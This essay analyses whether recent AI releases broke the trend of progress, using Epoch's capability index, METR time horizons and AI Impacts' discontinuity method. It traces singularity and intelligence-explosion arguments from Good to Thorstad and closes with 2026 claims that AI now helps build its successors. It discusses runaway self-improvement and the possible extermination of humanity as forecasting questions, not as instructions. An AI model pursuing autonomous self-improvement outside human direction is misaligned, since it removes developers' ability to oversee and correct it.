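# Whether recent AI releases broke the trend of progress, and the evidence on recursive self-improvement

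## How progress in AI is measured and what counts as a break

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought. Most people now use the term to mean large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell them as assistants. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first to reach a mass public, in November 2022, and stronger models have followed every few months. People often treat two claims about these years as one. The first is that AI since ChatGPT marks a sharp break in technological progress. The second is that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement.

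A break in the trend and recursive self-improvement can each happen without the other. A company can get well ahead of the trend by training a much bigger model, with no help from AI in the research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts a bigger model among four possible explanations for one burst of progress at Anthropic, only one of which is a feedback loop. A feedback loop can also run without a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* doesn't strictly count such a loop as a discontinuity, because each turn would be only a little faster than the last, though a fast enough loop would look much like one from outside. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*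 likewise makes its case for accelerating software progress without assuming any sudden jump in capability.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers so that the model gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person grades the attempts, and training makes the kind of answer that scored well more likely. This works best where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. After training, the model can also use more computation on each answer, typically by writing out long intermediate working first. Models trained to do this are called "reasoning models". Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out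 that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months of 2024, so it is hard to credit any one of them with what followed.

The inputs to progress in AI are computation, people, data and methods. Computation includes training compute, which goes into models that a company will use or release, and research compute, which goes into experiments and research agents. "Software progress" means any improvement in algorithms, data or methods that gets more capability from the same computation. A jump in progress could come from any of the four inputs. Recursive self-improvement would first affect people and methods, because it consists of AI doing the researchers' work.

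### The capability index

AI models are usually tested on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score. Within a year or two, the best models get nearly everything right, and the score no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The research institute Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, which has models on the index, funded the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

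The core is one equation. Model $m$ has a capability $C_m$. Benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the known scores as closely as possible. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale without having taken the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

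The same gain on the index raises scores more on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. An increase from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve relating the index to expected scores, one index point adds about two percentage points on WeirdML and five on ARC-AGI.

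The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so every predicted score stays the same. The predicted scores also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are halved and all the slopes are doubled. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine the rest. Because the zero is arbitrary, the scores don't mean that a model at 150 is 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that only comparisons are valid, such as whether the slope of the trend has changed.

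Individual scores are also fairly imprecise. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of about 134, with an interval from 130 to 139. Scores of old models shift a little whenever new results enter the fit. A single score also doesn't show how a model's abilities vary by task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their index scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI. It adds internal benchmarks, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so a point on one index need not equal a point on the other.

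The index can be used to separate software progress from growth in training compute. Ho and colleagues write capability as $C = k \log F + b$, where $F$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods. They estimated $k$ from families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. With $k$ fixed, they estimated how fast $b$ rose among the best models, and from that how much less compute a given score needed each year. Their central estimate was about six times less, with a range from 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no software progress. Any later argument that relies on a precise rate of software progress is subject to that uncertainty.

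### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a measure with a more intuitive unit. The paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them METR paid professionals to do the task against the clock. Models then try each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it as

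$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same fit: $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of four hours. If $\beta$ is 1, its 80% horizon is one hour; if $\beta$ is 2, it is two hours. So "the" horizon of a model already depends on how much reliability one asks for.

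METR works with the logarithm of time, so the natural step on this measure is a doubling. Zero on the logarithmic scale is as arbitrary as zero on the index, because it marks a horizon of one minute if the chart uses minutes and one hour if it uses hours. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the task is operating a computer by sight.

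The horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the human did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this human is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, because, unlike most jobs, the test tasks are tidy and a computer can grade them.

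METR's horizon estimates are imprecise, especially for the strongest models. The error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and could double the 80% horizons. Better results can even lower a model's horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without those few mistakes on easy tasks. Few tasks in the suite take longer than a day's work, and METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable.

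The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the capability score ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the index launched, a rise of about five points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, if the index climbed 15 points a year, the horizon would double three times, becoming eight times as long each year. Steady progress on the index therefore appears as an increasingly steep curve when the horizon is plotted in hours.

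### Three shapes that look alike at first

A *jump* is a single advance after which progress resumes its old pace. An *acceleration* is a lasting rise in the pace, either a single increase that holds or a continuing one. The example below uses an invented index that had been gaining 15 points a year.

| Year | Old trend | Jump, then old slope | New, steeper slope | Rate keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
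| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 130 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 |
| 4 | 160 | 170 | 190 | 220 |
| 5 | 175 | 185 | 215 | 275 |

In year 2, all three departures give a reading of 140, so anyone looking at the index that year can tell that the trend broke but not which departure occurred. By year 5, the jump still puts the index 10 points ahead of the old trend, or eight months at the old rate. The steeper slope puts it two years and eight months ahead, and the rising rate more than six and a half years ahead. A feedback loop can produce the rising rate in the last column, but so might a company that increased its spending by more each year.

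Real progress can also look like an acceleration while it is happening and like a jump afterwards. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Two years at the faster rate followed by a return to the slower one would leave AI permanently about two years ahead of the old trend.

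Statistical tests provide limited evidence of a break. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress, their method detected it within two or three months. But in simulations with no change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation. Epoch AI fits eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checks which best predicts results not used to fit them. Several curves often do about equally well, so this approach can show that progress sped up without showing which kind of growth replaced the old one.

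### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, worked out a way to put a size on jumps in any technology. A discontinuity, in this usage, is an advance that puts a measure well above what its past trend predicted, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress it delivered ahead of time. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is simple:

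$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The same calculation works for AI. If an index rises 15 points a year and the last record was 140, the trend reaches 145 four months later. A new model that scores 150 at that point is 5 points above the trend. Five points is four months of progress at that rate, so the model is four months ahead of schedule.

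AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit technologies such as pyramids and ships, but hardly any AI release could meet them. On an index that gains 15 points a year, a moderate discontinuity would be a jump of 150 points, and GPT-5 scores only 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Months of progress are a more useful unit for AI, because a finding of "no discontinuity" by the AI Impacts standard is weak evidence that a release was ordinary.

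Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported what the group found in 37 technological trends (the same post's summary says 38). Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of earlier progress at once:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and the second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
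- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor of 1987

Another five events each equalled between ten and a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. A further 48 technically counted as jumps, but the past trends were so irregular that these should not have been very surprising.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found at least one large and clear discontinuity in 32% of its trends. It treats such rates as something like an upper bound on the odds of a jump in a randomly chosen technology, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps and asked the public to suggest some. Neither of the investigation's two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

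Jumps and accelerations tended to occur together. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. But the Egyptian pyramids were a jump without an acceleration, since nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The printing press brought a lasting change of pace, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43, but the evidence for a jump is unclear.

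### How the choice of line makes or removes a break

Every number in that list depends on a judgement about the past trend. AI Impacts normally assumes that the trend was a straight line or exponential. On that assumption, the largest Royal Navy ships show a series of jumps, and the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But warship sizes had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the warships show no jumps, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

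The starting date matters as much. Land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more if one straight line is fitted to the whole history. When AI Impacts divided the history into shorter periods and fitted a line to each, it found four such jumps, of 12 to 25 years. The result also depends on exactly what is measured. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time.

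Changing from an ordinary to a logarithmic scale can remove a break or create one. Suppose the best model's time horizon is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours in successive years. On an ordinary scale, the first four readings rise by an average of 2.3 hours a year, so the last gain of 8 hours equals about 3.4 years of progress, and the final model appears 2.4 years early. On a logarithmic scale, the series is a straight line with no break, because the horizon doubles every year. Now suppose the best model's error rate on a benchmark is 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% in successive years. Accuracy rises by 4 percentage points in the last year, after an average of nearly 12 a year, which looks like a slowdown. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the same step is 2.3 years of progress in one year, a jump of 1.3 years. AI Impacts guarded against this problem in image recognition by checking the error rate,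 its logarithm and its inverse, and found no ten-year jump on any of them.

Measures of AI progress have the same problem. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its set of tasks, mostly because scores for older models dropped while those for recent ones rose. A reader comparing the two figures would have seen an acceleration caused by the change in the test.

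A commenter on the forum post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects to this approach because people choose which trend lines to draw after they know the outcome. The objection is reasonable for ChatGPT, since the capability index and the time horizon both date from 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT's release. It is weaker for the 2026 models, which were released after both measures were public.

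## What "technological singularity" originally meant

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* defines it as a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving meaningful results. A simple example is 1/x as x approaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density. Writers on technology borrowed the word for different ideas. Some meant that change becomes extremely fast, some that nobody can predict what happens after a certain date, and some that machines start to improve themselves.

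### Von Neumann's conversation

The idea of a technological singularity reached print in an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who founded game theory and helped plan the first electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had until then.

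That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam paraphrases it, gives no date, and doesn't make clear which of the two men brought up the singularity. The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata in his last years. It comes straight after his worry that people might one day lose interest in the science of his time. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function swings wildly instead of simply growing. If von Neumann meant it that way, he was talking about unpredictability more than speed, but we can't tell from the obituary whether he did.

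### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the self-improving machine. In a lecture at IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, argued that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can put it to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. He thought that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form, which goes in steps:

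1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. This is the "intelligence explosion".
5. Human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

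Step 3 is true almost by definition, but step 4 needs further assumptions. A machine could be a better designer than any engineer and still be unable to design a machine better than itself. Even if every machine improves on the last, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first successor is 10% better than the original, the next is 5% better than that, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, yet the total gain never reaches 22%. An explosion requires improvements that stay large and keep coming quickly, and the first three steps guarantee neither.

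Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. He was more accurate about the method. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's language models are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to Good's idea. In an interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalled first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983, he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He had already noticed the problem in science fiction,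 where a writer who wanted to set a realistic story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Vinge made a fuller statement ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

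Vinge listed four routes to the singularity, not all of which depend on AI: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He explained the consequences by comparing humans with animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind able to run such trials even faster would be as far from us as we are from the animals.

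He distinguished this from von Neumann's idea, which he read as being about ordinary progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also doubted that speed alone would be enough. He called a human-level mind running a million times faster "weakly superhuman", and contrasted it with a stronger kind. To illustrate the difference, he used the example of a dog's mind running at high speed, since a thousand years of dog thoughts might not add up to one human insight.

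Vinge described what people would see if the singularity didn't happen. If the human brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have some very powerful machines, but no runaway growth in machine intelligence. He thought they'd probably remember the period as a golden age and also as the end of progress.

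### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the emphasis back on the pace of change. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology speeds up because each generation of tools helps to build the next. As a technology gets more useful, people also put more resources into it, which speeds up its progress further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

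He concluded from such trends that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. A century of progress at the rate of 2001 would then take 25 years, and the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years' worth. The arithmetic works if each decade counts in full at the rate reached by its end: 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second, and so on to 10,240 in the tenth. With smooth doubling, the century would bring nearer 15,000 years' worth, and the first 100 years' worth would take 30 years. A much bigger problem is that "a year of progress" has no unit. Computer speed per dollar is measurable, but to draw conclusions about progress in general, Kurzweil has to assume that technology as a whole moves at a comparable rate.

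Kurzweil (2005) devoted a section of *The Singularity Is Near* to setting a date for the singularity, and the forum LessWrong's entry on the term gives 2045 as the year he is known for. He uses the word for the steep part of an exponential curve as it looks to people living through it, and he says the growth stays finite and has no mathematical break. He accepts that change will be too fast for unaided humans to follow, but he rejects the idea that nobody can say anything about what comes afterwards.

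### Three meanings

By 2007 these ideas had become thoroughly mixed up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated them in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past understates what is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies quite precisely | Kurzweil |
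| Limit on prediction ("event horizon") | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | The loop runs away quickly and creates superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who predicts what machines will do in 2099 by extending today's hardware trend assumes that they can predict a world run by minds smarter than their own, and that those minds won't make hardware improve any faster.

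Each of the three core claims could be true without the other two. Technology could accelerate for another century as more people go into research and get better tools, even if no machine ever matches a human scientist. Change would then be fast, but people could still understand it. Or a laboratory could build one superhuman machine that can't improve on its own design. Its decisions might baffle everyone, even if the pace of technology hardly changed. An intelligence explosion could start after decades of stagnation and run for a year inside one company before it used up the available computers. Observers who knew how many computers there were might predict roughly where it would stop.

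The strong claim about prediction goes too far in any case. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He points out that to know where Deep Blue will move, you have to play as well as it does. But a weak player who can't guess any of its moves can still predict that it will beat him.

### When a growing quantity reaches infinity

Kurzweil's growth never becomes infinite, but a feedback loop can behave quite differently on paper. Let $x$ be the level of technology and $k$ a constant. If technology grows in proportion to its own level,

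$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx, \qquad x(t) = x_0 e^{kt}$$

then growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. Take $x_0 = 1$ and a doubling every year. After 10 years $x$ is 1,024, and after 100 years it is a number with 31 digits. It is enormous, but it is finite at every date.

Now let growth depend on slightly more than the current level:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^{1+e}, \qquad x(t) = \left(x_0^{-e} - ekt\right)^{-1/e}$$

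For any $e$ above 0, the bracket reaches zero and $x$ becomes infinite at the finite time $T = 1/(e\,k\,x_0^{e})$. This is hyperbolic growth. With $x_0 = 1$, $k = 0.1$ and $e = 1$, the formula reduces to $x = 1/(1 - 0.1t)$. The first doubling takes 5 years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 years.

A much smaller $e$ also leads to infinity, only later. Here is the case $e = 0.1$ beside an exponential, with $k = 0.1$ for both:

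| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic, $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 90 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 100 | 22,026 | infinite |

Over the first ten years, the curves differ by about 5%. Measures of AI are much less precise than that, so we can't tell from a few years of data which curve the world is on.

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, wrote down a model of this kind well before the current debate. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that computer scientists double the computing power available per dollar every four years. Once machines can do the work of a computer scientist, money can buy more of them. Let $c$ be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community as 1. Let $x$ be computing power per dollar and $R$ the yearly spending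 on artificial researchers. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

The first equation describes how fast spending adds researchers. The second makes the improvement rate of computers proportional to the number of researchers, and a four-year doubling at $c = 1$ fixes $A$ at 0.173. Dividing one equation by the other gives $x$ in terms of $c$, and putting that back into the first gives

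$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

Once $c$ is large, the squared term dominates, so this is the hyperbolic case with $e = 1$. At $R = 1$, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones, and $c$ becomes infinite after four to five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than five times as long, because almost all the growth comes from the feedback loop.

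Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. In the example with $e = 1$, the twentieth doubling has to happen in five minutes and the thirtieth in about a third of a second. Nobody can build a chip factory in five minutes, and computers need energy and materials that exist in limited amounts. One of these limits must slow the doublings before year 10.

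But we can't tell from the equation where the bend comes. It could come after technology has doubled once, in which case the loop would matter little, or after it has grown a millionfold. Solomonoff settled for a factor of at least 100 within his 11 years. He noted that even this depended on computing costs continuing to fall, which would require technologies nobody had yet discovered, and for those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

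### Chalmers's version and its defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that readers could see which parts carry the weight. He writes AI for a machine of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

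1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build more intelligent ones, such as a war, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or the machines themselves not to continue. Chalmers's timescale is also much looser than Vinge's, since he uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. The argument could be sound even if AI has done nothing unusual since 2022.

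Chalmers bases premise 2 on "extendible methods", ways of building a mind that people can improve further. The LessWrong summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"* explains that if programmers reach human-level AI through machine learning, further work of the same kind should take them beyond it. Copying a human brain into software might not be extendible, but the copied brain could help find a method that is. Premise 3 repeats Good's loop, in which a machine better than us at designing machines improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself.

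Premise 3 requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Otherwise the gains shrink, as in the 10%, 5%, 2.5% series above. Chalmers thought more than proportionate gains were more likely, because a modest difference in ability between people, such as Alan Turing and an average person, seems to make a huge difference to what they can design. But that comparison covers only one step within the human range, and an explosion needs many steps beyond it. Yudkowsky himself later made the returns on reinvested intelligence the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and called it an open problem.

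### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, another philosopher, challenges this growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that growth that keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude would be so unusual that predicting it requires strong evidence, and he thinks its defenders have offered far too little. He also gives specific reasons to expect the growth to slow.

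Good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Solomonoff's second equation leaves this out, because in his model a fixed number of researchers always takes the same time to achieve each doubling.

The usual reply is that in a feedback loop the number of researchers grows too. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, a millionfold increase. If the research workforce had grown in step with density, it would have grown a millionfold while difficulty rose 18-fold. So harder ideas don't stop a loop if each improvement adds enough researchers to produce the next one. Chips are an exceptionally favorable example for the defenders, however, and the current argument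 is mostly about the same ratio for AI software, known as $r$.

Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. Suppose that 80% of the time on a research project is spent thinking and programming, and 20% waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinkers would finish the project only five times faster. Solomonoff had argued that a single large machine should be more productive than the same computing power split among separate scientists, because its parts can share everything they know instead of talking. That might well produce better ideas, but it doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. To get past the factor of five, the machines would have to learn as much from fewer or faster experiments, which is possible, but a defender has to argue for it.

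Physical limits are a weaker objection to the singularity than they first appear. Energy, materials and the size of atoms rule out infinite growth, but none of the careful authors predicted it. Chalmers's argument requires only that the limits on intelligence be far above the human level. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over. Physical limits seriously weaken the case for a singularity only if they slow progress early, which depends on the particular technologies.

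Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly while computing power has grown exponentially. But this argument depends on the choice of scale. A lead of 400 rating points in chess means odds of about ten to one in expected score, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds against a fixed opponent. Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have the same problem when they talk of machines a thousand times more intelligent than people, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

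These replies show only that an explosion is possible, whereas Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen. Thorstad seems right about the burden of proof. The case for sustained runaway growth depends on how fast returns fall in AI research, and neither Good's definition nor Chalmers's premises establish that rate.

### What each meaning would require us to observe

Accelerating change would show up as doubling times that keep getting shorter on the same measure, over decades and in more than one technology. Kurzweil's series of computer prices is the right kind of evidence, whether or not his conclusions are correct. One fast year in one industry is not evidence of accelerating change, and neither is steady exponential growth, because its doubling time is constant.

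A limit on prediction is harder to test, since people often fail to predict things. The evidence would be that forecasters with good track records began to fail at shorter and shorter range, judged by forecasts they had written down in advance. For Vinge's version, the failures would also have to come from the actions of something smarter than the forecasters, so failing to foresee a company's unannounced product wouldn't count.

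An intelligence explosion would require machines to design better machines, and each generation to make the next arrive sooner or improve by more. Any comparison between generations would have to account for differences in money, staff and computers. An explosion could begin without an economy-wide boom, though economists have looked for signs of a singularity in growth data.

A popular chatbot satisfies none of these conditions by itself. Its user numbers measure how many people find it useful and easy to get. Engineers may also use it to help build its successor, which would be relevant to Good's loop, but the evidence would be how quickly they produce better models and how much of that speed comes from the chatbot.

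## Three views of what is happening

AI companies now use their own models heavily to build the next ones. Hardly anyone who follows the subject disputes this, but people disagree about where it leads. One camp thinks that a feedback loop like the one Good described has started and will keep getting faster. Another thinks that AI helps to make AI much as iron tools helped to make iron, and that money and chips still determine the speed of progress. A third thinks that test scores overstate the models' abilities, and that the rest of the world will take decades to adopt them, whatever happens inside the labs.

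Some of the disagreement is only about what "recursive self-improvement" means. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use the term whenever AI helps make better models, while others keep it for AI that does the whole job alone. AI has helped in the first way for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. No AI has yet done the whole job alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

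Using two separate terms avoids the confusion. In *assisted acceleration*, AI speeds up the research while people choose the goals and direct the work. In *autonomous self-improvement*, AI systems plan and build their successors with little or no human involvement.

### A self-reinforcing acceleration has begun

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He runs a company that sells AI models and went public two months later, so he gains if people believe the models are powerful. But he also concluded that companies, including his own, should slow down.

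Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a much more detailed argument in May. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, relied mostly on public evidence and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are software, and AI can now write software. On SWE-bench, a test made of real problems from public code projects, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%.
2. AI can work through long tasks. The 50% time horizon rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, and many chores in AI research take a person only a few hours.
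3. AI is getting good at the particular skills of AI research, such as reproducing published results and making training run faster.
4. AI systems can manage other AI systems, so one of them can direct a team.
5. AI research advances mainly through engineering. People make a working system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat.
6. AI can therefore do most of the work of building its successor, even if it isn't very creative.

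For step 3, Clark cites several tests. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results from its code, and the best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In another test, Anthropic has its models speed up the training of a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to make the training four times faster.

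The test closest to building a successor gave a weaker result. In PostTrainBench, AI agents train small open models further to do well on a given benchmark. The best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers trained. Clark considers the agents' result "already quite meaningful" because those researchers work at leading companies. But it is about half the human score, and the models are far smaller than those that matter for recursive self-improvement.

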